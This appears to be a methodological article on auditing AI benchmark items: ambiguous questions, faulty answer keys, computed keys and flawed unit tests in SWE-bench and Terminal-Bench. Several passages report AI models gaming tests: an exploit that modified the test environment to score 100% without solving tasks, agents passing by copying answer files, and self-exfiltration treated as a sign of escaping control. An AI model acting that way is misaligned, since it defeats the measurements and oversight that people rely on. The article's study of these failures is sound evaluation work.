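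A test builder may deliberately include impossible items to check whether models can identify them. The answer key for these items must be "no solution", and the question must allow that answer. In Apple's prompt, the question was how everyone should cross the river, which implies that a crossing is possible.

### Missing premises and double readings

A program can rarely count the answers to a question written in ordinary language. A judge can instead list every fact that a solution needs and quote the words in the item that supply it. For the version of Nadia's item without the notebook price, the list has two quantities and two prices, and the judge will find nothing to quote for the notebook price. In programming tasks, the missing fact is often a detail that appears only in the hidden tests.

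The judge should then try to describe two situations that both fit the text but have different answers. For example, Nadia pays $7 if the notebooks cost $0.50 and $9 if they cost $1. Such a pair proves that the item lacks information, and a person can confirm it in seconds. This step also removes many false alarms. A judge that lists assumptions will probably include some that no sensible solver would question, such as that Nadia pays no sales tax. A person has to decide whether two competent solvers might make different assumptions.

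When an item's wording is ambiguous, the judge can write each reading as a separate, unambiguous question and solve them all. The ambiguity is harmless if the answers agree, but if they differ, as with "20 pencils and 4 notebooks at $0.50 each", the builder needs to rewrite the item. The judge should not see the recorded answer at this stage, because it may then choose whichever reading produces that answer.

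Asking for specific faults seems to work better than asking for an overall grade. In *ErrEval*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to label generated questions about a passage with faults such as "vague", "incomplete" and "information not mentioned". They then gave these labels to a judge model that rated whether each question was answerable. The labels raised the judge's correlation with human ratings from 0.21 to 0.34 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.40 to 0.46 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only from 0.33 to 0.34 for GPT-4o. Newer models may do better, but a correlation below 0.5 is too weak for a builder to discard items based on the judge's ratings alone.

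### Solving an item from the released materials

Some items depend on information that the generator had but the solver doesn't, such as the rest of a document. *FactoryBench* (2026), a set of 69,691 questions about sensor data from industrial robots, shows only a few seconds of a recording with each question. If a robot hits an object for a fraction of a second and the excerpt misses that moment, the answer "collision" is correct, but nobody can work it out from the excerpt. If the recording lasts 20 seconds, the collision happens halfway through, and a program picks a 5-second excerpt at random, the excerpt has a two-thirds chance of missing the collision.

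The builders solved this by recording where the evidence for each fault appears. An excerpt about a collision must contain the moment of impact, and one about a misaligned peg must overlap the part of the task in which the robot inserts it. If the program can't meet a requirement, it discards the item when the evidence is essential and flags it when the evidence is only helpful. In pilot runs without these rules, some items showed no trace of the fault, which made the test look harder than it was.

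The most direct check is to have someone solve the items from exactly what the test-taker will receive. A robotics expert worked on 60 *FactoryBench* items for two days, using analysis programs but no language model to answer them. The first two levels of the test cover the robot's state and the effects of events, and the third covers what would have happened under different conditions.

| Level | Items | Expert's score | Best model's score |
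|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 37 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The scores on the first two levels are strong evidence that most of those items are solvable. The third level is still in doubt, because the expert got only 3 of the 10 items completely right. A solver's success shows that an item can be solved, but a solver may fail because the item is broken, because it is difficult or because they made a mistake.

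The builders later released worked solutions for 102 items. An independent solver attempted 20 of these without seeing the stored answers and matched 19. With so few items, the true failure rate could still be about 20%. The builders had already excluded or repaired items with known defects, so the failure rate may be higher in the unfiltered test.

A related check replaces the evidence with noise. If scores stay the same, the models may not need the evidence. On the third level of *FactoryBench*, the scores of four models fell by 8 to 18 percentage points, to chance or below, when random numbers replaced the sensor readings. On the first level, scores barely changed, but they were already close to chance or below it with the real data, so they had little room to fall. The result is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the wording of first-level items gives away much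 of the answer. This check is informative only for models that do well on the original items.

### Several correct options, or none

A multiple-choice item can be faulty even if the question is clear, because two options may be correct, or none. A builder can show a solver one option at a time and ask whether it correctly answers the question. If the solver accepts no options or more than one, the item needs attention. *FactoryBench* can test each option with ordinary code, because each is a statement that a program can check against the recording's labels.

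Builders should not rely on a model to flag items whose options are all wrong. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) replaced the correct option with "No Answer" in items from four benchmarks. Three small models chose "No Answer" only 17–41% of the time on average and otherwise picked a wrong option.

Song and Park also replaced all the wrong options with the names of cities. The correct answer should then be obvious, so if models still don't choose it, the question or the answer key may be faulty. Accuracy rose to at least 98.5% on every benchmark, but the models still got 30 items wrong. The city names caused 21 of these errors, for example when the question asked which option was *not* true of something. The other nine items seemed to have real faults, including three wrong keys.

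On 373 MMLU questions that Gema and colleagues' experts had also checked, this method flagged 2 of the 9 faulty ones and no sound ones. Adding a judge raised recall from 22% to 44% but lowered precision from 100% to 36%. Nine faulty questions are too few for reliable estimates. The method also can't detect a second correct option, because it removes every option except the keyed one.

### Guessing from the options alone

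If a solver can pick the right option without reading the question, the item may not test what it is meant to. To check for this, the builder shows the solver only the options and compares its accuracy with chance. When Song and Park did this with four-option items, their models scored 27% on CommonsenseQA, close to the 25% expected by chance. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a short description, they scored 58% without the description and 73% with it.

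A correct guess from the options alone doesn't always mean the item is bad. If the options are motor oil, a soda can, styrofoam plates and leftover medicine, a solver may work out that the question is about recycling and choose the can. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) therefore asked three models to choose an option and guess the missing question. They counted an item as having a shortcut only if the majority choice was right and a judge found that the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models chose correctly for 83% of items, but only 6% had a shortcut by this definition.

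Lucky guesses can still inflate the result. With four options, random guessing would get 25% of items right, usually with the wrong question. The highest shortcut rate in the study was 23%, for SocialIQA, so many of those items may have no shortcut. A builder can reduce this problem by requiring several models to succeed separately, since three independent random guesses would all be right for only 1.6% of items.

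### An audit of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues ran this check on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, most of them human-written. They also searched the web for exact or nearly exact copies of the items, and had a judge apply 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Some of the rules concern validity, such as having one right answer and plausible wrong ones. Others are closer to style, such as putting numerical options in order or avoiding "none of the above".

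| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | Found online | Break two or more rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Exam writers | 24% | 25% |
| MMLU | Mostly exam writers | 45% | 64% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with a language model | 6% | 77% |
| SocialIQA | Crowdworkers | 0% | 95% |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers | 47% | 97% |
| HellaSwag | A language model | 0% | 100% |

The last column gives the share of items the judge flagged for breaking two or more rules, which is not the share that are faulty. It is 64% for MMLU, whereas Gema and colleagues' experts found faults in about 6.5% of items. The figures differ partly because many violations don't prevent anyone from answering, and partly because the judge can raise a false alarm on any of the 19 rules. If it wrongly flagged 5% of its checks at random, about 25% of perfect items would appear to break two or more rules, the same share as it flagged on the SAT.

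The judge's reliability varied with the material. For the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reported accuracy and F1 score imply a precision of about 62% and a recall of about 70% on a sample of benchmark items chosen to include many suspected violations. On student exams, where violations were rarer, precision was about 29% and recall about 61%. The web search had a precision of 86%, but it missed over 40% of the copies that people found.

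Items that broke two or more rules tended to be harder for models. On MMLU, ten models averaged 77% on these items and 83% on the rest. Confusing wording may have caused some of the difference, but these items may also cover harder material.

For someone generating items, the most useful finding is that revising a test can introduce more faulty options. MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU that uses wrong options written by a language model to make the test harder. The judge found implausible wrong options in 17% of its items, up from 7% in MMLU, and wrong options that were actually correct in 22%, up from 10%. In one item about how an atomic number changes, the key is "zero", but the model added "does not change" as a wrong option, so a solver who understands the question can still lose the mark.

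The larger number of options alone may explain the increase. MMLU has four options per question, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten. If each option meant to be wrong has a 3% chance of being correct, an item with three such options has a 9% chance of having more than one correct answer, and an item with nine has a 24% chance. A builder who adds options therefore needs to check every new one.

Automatic filtering can also make some faults more common. In GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, the share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. After any repair, the builder should rerun all the checks, including those the item passed before.

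### Questions about a model's behaviour

Some items test whether a model has a tendency, such as seeking power or agreeing with whatever the user believes. These items have no correct answer in the usual sense, and the key instead records the answer meant to reveal the tendency. Such an item is valid only if giving that answer really shows the tendency.

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) presents 154 datasets generated with language models, many of them of this kind. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, which is good evidence that the labels fit the wording. Most people would accept, for instance, that agreeing with "I want more influence over others" expresses a desire for power.

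A model's agreement with a statement is weak evidence of what the model will do. It may say yes because it tends to agree with any statement, or because the prompt leads it to play a character. If a model agrees with 80 of 100 statements that express a desire for power and 75 of 100 that express the opposite, most of the apparent desire is a habit of agreeing. A test builder should therefore include opposite statements, vary the wording and the order of the options, and have people label the items without seeing the intended label.

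A model may consistently answer that it does not want power and still take it when it has the chance, so developers now also place models in simulated tasks and record what they do. The test builder then has to rule out innocent explanations for the recorded action. For example, a model that copies its own files to another server might seem to be trying to escape human control, but not if the instructions asked for a backup.

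## Computing the answer key with a program

An item with exactly one answer can still have the wrong key. If a language model writes the keys, someone has to check each one. For *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024), models wrote questions with solutions, and people changed 130 of the questions and 97 of the solutions before releasing a set of 210. Some edits only fixed typing errors or made a question harder, so these counts aren't error rates, but an annotator had to spend time on every item.

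Template filling avoids most of this work if ordinary code can compute the answer. Once the builder has checked the template, the rules for filling it, and the answer program, that program can supply the key for thousands of new items.

### From one seed item to many items

Cheng and colleagues call this combination an executable specification. Their system, VeRA, writes one automatically for each problem in an existing benchmark. A specification consists of a template *T*, a generator *G* and an answer program *V*. To make an item, the computer draws a set of values *θ* = *G*(*r*), where *r* is a source of random numbers, and puts them into the template to get the question *T*(*θ*). It then runs *V*(*θ*), which returns the answer and whether the values are valid. The computer keeps the item only if the values are valid.

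In the example of Alice's apples, *θ* contains two names and the numbers *n* and *k*. The generator's limits allow 4,851 pairs of numbers, and the single line *n* − *k* computes the key for every pair. GPT-5 wrote the specifications for all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set for about $100. Problems from the AIME, a US competition for strong high-school students, cost about $11 each.

VeRA makes same-computation items, which have new numbers, names, wording or language, and hardened items, which change the problem itself. In one AIME problem, triangle *ABC* has a circumscribed circle with centre *O* and radius *R* = 13, and an inscribed circle with centre *I* and radius *r* = 6. The lines *IA* and *OI* are perpendicular, and the solver has to find *AB* · *AC*. The answer is 6*Rr*, or 468. A same-computation variant sets *R* to 89 and *r* to 22 and asks the question in Spanish, so the key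 becomes 11,748. A hardened variant replaces the right angle with an angle of 60°, which requires a new answer program.

### What each check can catch

VeRA first compiles the code and runs it on sampled values. It rejects a specification if the code crashes or if the generator produces no valid values or only degenerate ones. A language model then checks the finished questions for contradictions and ambiguous wording. If a specification fails, GPT-5 receives the error and tries again, up to 20 times per seed item.

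Seed anchoring, the rule that the program must reproduce the seed item's known answer, applies only to same-computation items. It rules out many mistakes, but it tests the program on only one set of inputs. With 5 apples and 2 given away, a faulty program that returns *k* + 1, where *k* is the number given away, also gets the correct answer of 3. With 20 apples and 7 given away, it returns 8 instead of 13. A builder can catch such errors by solving two or three other items from the same template by a different method.

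Seed anchoring also relies on the seed item's key. If that key is wrong, the check rejects a correct program and accepts one that reproduces the error. GSM8K contains known faults, yet all 1,319 of its test questions produced a passing specification on the first attempt. Some of these programs may reproduce a fault, and no expert audited the GSM8K variants. Some indirect evidence suggests that rewriting removed more faults than it preserved. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the original questions, but only 10 in a sample with one variant of each question.

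For hardened items, VeRA instead checks whether a judge can tell the computed answer from altered ones. The judge, also GPT-5, receives the question, the seed item's solution and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. It does this five times, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one. The item passes if the judge accepts the program's answers and rejects the altered ones in at least four of the five trials.

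| Situation | Trials that go as required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program is right and the judge solves the problem | 5 | Pass |
| The program is wrong and the judge solves the problem | At most 3 | Fail |
| The judge accepts every answer | 2 | Fail |
| The judge makes the same mistake as the program | 5 | Pass |
| The judge guesses at random | 2.5 on average | Passes 19% of the time |

On 50 AIME items that people had also assessed, the check wrongly accepted one and wrongly rejected three. Requiring all five trials to succeed would have avoided the false acceptance but caused 14 false rejections. The check is strict in practice. Among the hardened candidates from Beyond-AIME, a harder and less widely used set of competition problems, it rejected 44% of those that had already passed execution.

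The main weakness is in the fourth row of the table, where the same model writes the program and judges the answer. Judges are also unreliable on hard problems. In a separate experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, set to low reasoning effort, 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Only 55% of the answers it accepted were correct, and it accepted only about half of the correct ones. When five copies of the model with different instructions debated each answer, these figures rose to 93% and 64%, but each debate took up to 25 model calls.

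### What the experts found

Six auditors with scientific training then solved finished items without seeing the code and compared their answers with the keys. They accepted all 220 same-computation items from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Beyond-AIME. Eleven of these only repeated the seed item, because VeRA had failed to write a valid specification in 20 attempts. The result therefore rests on 209 new items, so the true error rate could still be about 1%.

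The hardened items were much worse, with experts initially accepting 1,733 of 2,299 (75.4%). Repairs and a second audit raised the number of usable items to 2,187 (95.1%). The initial acceptance rate was 90% for items based on 14 AIME problems and 64% for those based on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems chosen to be difficult for strong models.

VeRA also produced a batch of hardened items, for which a judge picked the hardest of up to five candidates for each seed item. The experts at first accepted fewer of these on every source, and only 54% on AMO-Bench. As with Humanity's Last Exam, choosing the hardest items also favored faulty ones. A builder can reasonably use new same-computation items after auditing a sample, but needs to have every hardened item checked. Otherwise, about a quarter of the hardened items would have gone into the test with a fault.

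### Three errors that execution missed

Simple examples show why running the code doesn't reveal the three kinds of fault that the auditors found in hardened items.

Some programs mishandled the boundary between whole numbers and fractions. Suppose a template asks how many boxes a shop needs for *n* pencils if each box holds *k*. A program might divide *n* by *k* and drop the remainder. For 20 pencils and boxes of 5, it returns 4, which is correct, so it would pass seed anchoring. For 22 pencils it also returns 4, but the shop needs 5 boxes.

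Other templates had two readings, although the program computed only one answer. For example, one version of the hardened triangle problem gives an angle of 60° between *IA* and *OI*, with *R* = 15 and *r* = 5. Two lines that cross at 60° also form an angle of 120°, so angle *AIO* could be either. In any triangle, *AB* · *AC* equals *IA*² + 4*Rr*. If angle *AIO* is 60°, *IA*² is 300 and the answer is 600. If it is 120°, *IA*² is 75 and the answer is 375. The original problem doesn't have this ambiguity because its lines are perpendicular, so both angles are 90°. The hardened question therefore has to specify angle *AIO*, even though the program runs without that information.

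The third fault is a set of values that makes the problem trivial, so that the key is right but the item no longer tests what it should. In the hardened apples template, if Alice buys as many apples as she gives away, she ends up with the number she started with, and the solver has nothing to calculate. In the original triangle problem, setting *R* to 2*r* forces the triangle to be equilateral, so a solver can skip the difficult geometry.

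Because one specification produces many items, a mistake in it can make many answer keys wrong. The faulty box program gives a wrong key whenever the pencils don't fill the last box, which happens four times out of five with boxes of 5. But fixing the specification once also corrects every later item. Cheng and colleagues fixed the code, reworded the template or narrowed the range of values, and then ran all the checks again.

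### Why accuracy fell on new versions of AIME problems

Same-computation items can also show whether a model depends on having seen the originals. Sixteen models answered each original and each variant five times, with these average results:

| Test | Type of problem | Originals | Variants | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy, widely circulated | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard, less circulated | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
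| AIME 2025 | Hard, circulated for a shorter time | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | Hard, widely circulated | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

All 16 models did worse on the AIME 2024 variants. If VeRA generally made hard problems harder or gave them wrong keys, accuracy on Beyond-AIME should have fallen too. The GSM8K result shows that new names and numbers don't make the models fail easy problems, but it is weak evidence about memorisation because the models can solve these problems without remembering them. The smaller drop on AIME 2025 also fits the idea that models become more familiar with problems as they circulate. When Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the variants instead of GPT-5, accuracy on AIME 2024 again fell about twice as much as on AIME 2025.

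Some failures seem to come from familiarity with the original problem. DeepSeek V3.2 solved a problem about placing chips on a 5×5 grid, but in a variant with a 1×2 grid, it treated the grid as 2×2. The variant is smaller, so the model probably failed because it carried over the square shape from the original.

Another failure is harder to interpret. In the original problem, each corner of an octagon is randomly green or purple, and the solver has to find the probability that some rotation moves every purple corner to a place that was green. Such a rotation always exists with three or fewer purple corners and never with five or more, so only the case of four needs counting. The variant has 12 corners, and the cases of four, five and six all need counting. Gemini 3 Pro solved the original but got the case of five wrong in the variant. Cheng and colleagues think the model again carried over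 its solution from the original, but the variant also takes more work, which may explain the error.

Part of the overall drop could be because the variants take more work to solve. Competition problems often use numbers that keep the calculations simple, and new values may not. Cheng and colleagues found that the variants for the two AIME years differed from their originals by similar amounts, but they note that the size of an edit doesn't measure how much harder a problem becomes. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems. A drop of 14 points equals about four problems going from always solved to never solved, so a few harder variants could substantially lower every model's score. The published 95% interval for the drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, covers variation between models but not between problems.

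The results with other writing models make an unlucky choice of numbers a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out the possibility that almost any change makes certain problems harder. Given the Beyond-AIME result, familiarity is probably the main cause, but how much it contributes is uncertain. As a better test, Cheng and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with problems published after all the models' training data ended. If familiarity is the cause, changing those problems should not lower accuracy.

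### Formal proofs as a source of keys

For some mathematical questions, no short program can compute the answer, but a program can check a proof of it. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program called the kernel can check every step. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, mostly from research mathematics. A question such as "What is the smallest *n* with property *P*?" has two gaps, one for the number and one for a proof that it has the property and no smaller number does. A test builder who fills both gaps can use the number as the key. The builder still has to check that the first gap contains an explicit number, because Lean would also accept an expression that just means "the smallest *n* with property *P*".

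The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the original question in ordinary language. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) sorts translation errors into 28 types. One comes from Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a question states that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* for all integers, a translation that uses natural numbers makes the statement false, because 3 − 5 + 5 then equals 5 instead of 3.

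A translation can also make a statement provable for the wrong reason. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an item about the smallest period of a sequence, meaning the smallest shift that leaves it unchanged. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period. But a shift of 0 leaves any sequence unchanged, so 0 counted as a period and no positive *N* could satisfy the assumption. Contradictory assumptions imply every conclusion, so even a wrong key for such an item could have a valid proof.

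Compiling the statement catches few of these errors. Wang and colleagues had a model insert errors into correct Lean statements, and 80% of the 70,832 altered statements still compiled. Translation errors are also common in published sets. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries in ProofNet, a human-written set of university-level problems. In *Formal Conjectures*, an audit of 100 statements found that 14 did not match their source. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least the same difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

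Automatic judges often miss such errors. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined Lean translations of human-written competition problems. An automatic judge translated each Lean statement back into English and compared it with the original. It approved 97% of one system's translations, while people approved about 66%. A small model that Wang and colleagues trained to find translation errors caught 84% of the errors they had inserted but only 65% of naturally occurring ones in another set.

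Experts sometimes approve incorrect translations too. Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Fyan*, rechecked 150 expert-approved translations and found that 8 were not equivalent to the original. Another 48 failed their stricter standard because they matched the original only with a further argument or an unstated assumption.

A weak judge is more likely to let an error through when a system makes repeated attempts. *FormaRL* (2025) reports that when a system tried eight translations per problem, the share of wrong translations that a judge rejected fell to 52% on competition problems and 16% on ProofNet. A drop is expected, since a judge that rejects a wrong translation 92% of the time has only about a 51% chance of rejecting eight in a row. VeRA runs the same risk when it keeps proposing specifications until one passes.

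Builders can get better evidence by testing the formal statement itself. *Formal Conjectures* checks its definitions by proving simple facts about them, much as VeRA checks a program against the seed item. It also runs automatic provers that try to prove and disprove the statements, and contributors then read the results. A surprisingly easy proof often exposes a missing condition. The ProofNet corrections came from a similar mix of manual reading, proof attempts, and searches for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions.

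None of this helps if the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how an AI system proved one version of a vaguely worded problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, although it was unclear whether he had meant that version. People had to decide which version to prove before the proof could count as an answer.

### Where the approach stops

Computed keys also limit how difficult an item can be. Using the hardest candidates, Cheng and colleagues lowered average accuracy from 84.9% to 58.6% on a set of AIME problems that models had nearly solved. But on AMO-Bench, average accuracy rose from 31.8% on the original problems to 44.6% on the ordinary hardened items. One likely reason is that a program must compute the answer, which favours problems that can be solved case by case. The judge also tends to reject the hardest items because it can't verify their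 answers. The method is therefore better at renewing a test that has become too easy than at extending one that is already hard.

A program can supply the key only when the answer is a function of values in the question. This rules out most conceptual science questions, questions about everyday situations and questions that ask for a proof in ordinary language. Programming tasks have many correct solutions, so they need unit tests instead of a single key.

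Cheng and colleagues used language models, not programs, to validate the answers to 871 variants of questions from GPQA-Diamond, a human-written set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Average accuracy hardly changed, from 79.27% to 79.42%, but this is weak evidence that the new keys are correct, because the models that validated them may make the same mistakes as the models that took the test.

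## Checking the tests that grade code

Programming tasks use unit tests instead of a single answer key. Faulty tests cause the same scoring errors as a wrong key, because they fail correct programs or pass programs that don't work.

### How hidden tests score a task

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a problem report with the change the project's programmers made to fix it. The model receives the report and the old code, but not the tests. OpenAI explains that two groups of tests are then run on the model's version. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes both before and after a correct fix, so it catches damage to the rest of the program. The model gets credit only if every test passes, so a single bad test can fail a correct solution.

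In programming competition problems, each test is an input with an expected output. In tasks where an AI agent works on a computer, the tests usually check the files the agent leaves behind.

### Five checks on a small function

Suppose a generator writes this task: "Write a function `duplicates(numbers)` that returns a list of the numbers that occur more than once, listing each only once." The reference solution, which the builder knows to be correct, goes through the list and adds a number to the result when it appears for the second time. Two hidden tests require the function to return [4, 2] for [4, 2, 4, 2, 7] and an empty list for [1, 2, 3].

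| Program | Result for [4, 2, 4, 2, 7] | Result for [1, 2, 3] | Verdict of the tests | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | [4, 2] | [] | Pass | Yes |
| Unfinished code that always returns an empty list | [] | [] | Fail | No |
| Sorts the numbers and compares neighbours | [2, 4] | [] | Fail | Yes |
| Adds a number every time it appears again | [4, 2] | [] | Pass | No |

The tests pass the three easiest checks: the reference solution passes, the unfinished code fails, and repeated runs give the same verdicts. But they reject the program that sorts the numbers, although the task doesn't mention order. They also accept the program in the last row, which wrongly returns [5, 5] for [5, 5, 5]. To find these faults, the builder has to try correct solutions that work differently and deliberately broken ones. Ignoring order when comparing lists and adding a test that requires [5]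 for [5, 5, 5] gives all four programs the right verdict.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) ran much the same checks on the official tests of several human-written benchmarks. One was τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests and a program inspects the resulting database. Of 146 airline and banking tasks, 89 passed every check. On 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On 33 others, the tests accepted at least one near-miss, meaning a solution with one step missing or one value slightly off.

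A check can fail even when the test is sound. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks, but Zhang and colleagues attributed this to their own computing environment. A builder should therefore run the reference solution on the same setup that will run the test. Deliberately broken solutions can also turn out to be correct. For the tasks where the reference solution passed, the researchers made 133 altered versions of its results, for example by cutting its script short. The tests accepted 44 of them, but only 10 of those violated a requirement of the task. Someone therefore has to read the accepted versions before counting them as faults in the tests.

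A passing reference solution shows only that one way of doing the task works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that agents may use approaches that differ from the reference solution. The model's developers also had an agent try to pass their tests with wrong or incomplete work. This is a sensible sixth check, since Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any task. It worked because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

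### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, progress on this set had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It picked the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

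They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted a related tool to show type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds, in its diagrams. The original fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The description never mentions that name, so a solution that calls its helper something else fails before the tests check any of its behaviour. In a problem from the mathematics library sympy, the original change fixed three faults in one function. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

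The 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 problems, because a model is much more likely to fail problems with overly strict tests. The rate for the whole set is at least 16.4%, since 82 of the 500 problems would be flawed even if the other 362 were all sound. Overly strict tests are probably rare among the other 362, since o3 consistently passed the tests for those problems. But tests that are too lenient could be common there, and an audit of failures would miss them.

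OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, which fits its evidence that models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of these tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

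The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a real gap in the description from one that a programmer could fill by looking at the project. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis.

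| Review | Judged broken | Share of the 286 flagged | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, with a researcher deciding | 200 | 70% | 27.4% |
| Engineers | 249 | 87% | 34.1% |

The faults fell into four main categories: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit a requirement, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The engineers agreed with the agents' categories in 74% of cases, and found several faults in the same task more often than the agents did. They differed most on tests that cover too little, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. One possible reason is that a lenient test, unlike an overly strict one, leaves no failed attempt for an agent to investigate.

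OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The figure may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision from October, removed 89 of the 731 tasks and repaired 391 others, or 66% in all. Some of those repairs probably fixed small defects that would not have changed a verdict, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing.

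OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro about five months after making it. It now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models, because tests from a project's history tend to check for one particular change instead of accepting any correct one.

Reviewers can also be wrong when they call a test too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) therefore required evidence when it used two AI models to audit 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training. To report an overly strict test, a model had to produce an alternative fix that the tests rejected. The audit found such tests in 1,091 tasks (48%), and both models confirmed 963 of these. Anyone can reproduce the rejections, but models still decided whether the rejected fixes were correct.

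### When models write both the solutions and the tests

Unlike a repository task, a fully generated task doesn't come with a fix that people wrote and used, so its builder needs another source for the expected outputs. A model is an unreliable source. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) compared model-written outputs with those of known correct programs on two collections of programming problems. The outputs matched in 75.6% of 1,039 tests on one collection and 70.8% of 541 tests on the other.

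*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies more on running code. The researchers generated competition-style tasks to train coding models, and had models write only the test inputs and several candidate solutions for each task. They ran every candidate on every input and took the most common output as the expected one. If six of eight programs print 12 and two print 10, the expected output is 12. They then chose the candidate that did best on half of these tests, giving more weight to larger inputs, and kept it only if it also did best on the other half.

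The method was tested on 500 human-written problems with known answers to measure its errors. With eight candidate solutions per problem, the vote gave the right output for 94.7% of the tests. The chosen solutions passed 92.15% of the known tests on average, but only 85% passed every test. The 85% figure matters more for a benchmark, because a reference solution that fails any valid test is wrong.

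On the generated tasks themselves, people checked a random sample of 150:

| Criterion | Share of the 150 tasks |
|---|---|
| Clear, complete task | 90.0% |
| Correct solution | 87.3% |
| Correct expected outputs | 87.3% |

12.7% of the solutions were wrong, and the same share of tasks had wrong expected outputs. However, 94% of the wrong outputs had a single cause. Some tasks asked for a function without saying how the program should read its input or print its result, and their tests expected empty output. Voting doesn't catch this, because programs that define a function without calling it all print nothing and so agree. Wu and colleagues added a simple rule that discards such tests. Anyone who generates tests can look for empty or identical expected outputs in a few minutes, and should do so before trying a more complicated check.

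The researchers also discarded the roughly 37% of tasks on which GPT-5 passed none of the generated tests, assuming that most of these tasks were unclear or faulty. That may be reasonable for training data, where losing a good task does little harm. In a benchmark, the same filter would also remove valid tasks that are too hard for the model, and those may be the most useful.

### Terminal-Bench 2, before and after release

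Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 human-written tasks for agents that work by typing commands, and its builders checked it unusually carefully. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a blog post by jonathanpgabor, reports that human reviewers spent an average of about three hours on each task, and that the builders also had an agent try to cheat on every task.

The blogger, jonathanpgabor, then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task, and asked it to rate the tests from 1 to 5. Fifteen tasks got a 3 or lower. On review, jonathanpgabor found real problems in ten of them, dismissed two as false alarms, and lacked the expertise to judge the other three. This is good precision for a check that takes little effort, but the evidence comes from one reviewer, who discloses a fellowship at a company that makes an auditing tool.

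In one of the faulty tasks, `fix-git`, an agent has to find lost changes to a website and merge them back. The agent could see a folder containing copies of the finished files, and the tests only compared file contents, so it could pass by copying the files. In another, `regex-log`, the reference solution breaks the instructions by accepting some badly formed internet addresses, but it passes because no test includes one.

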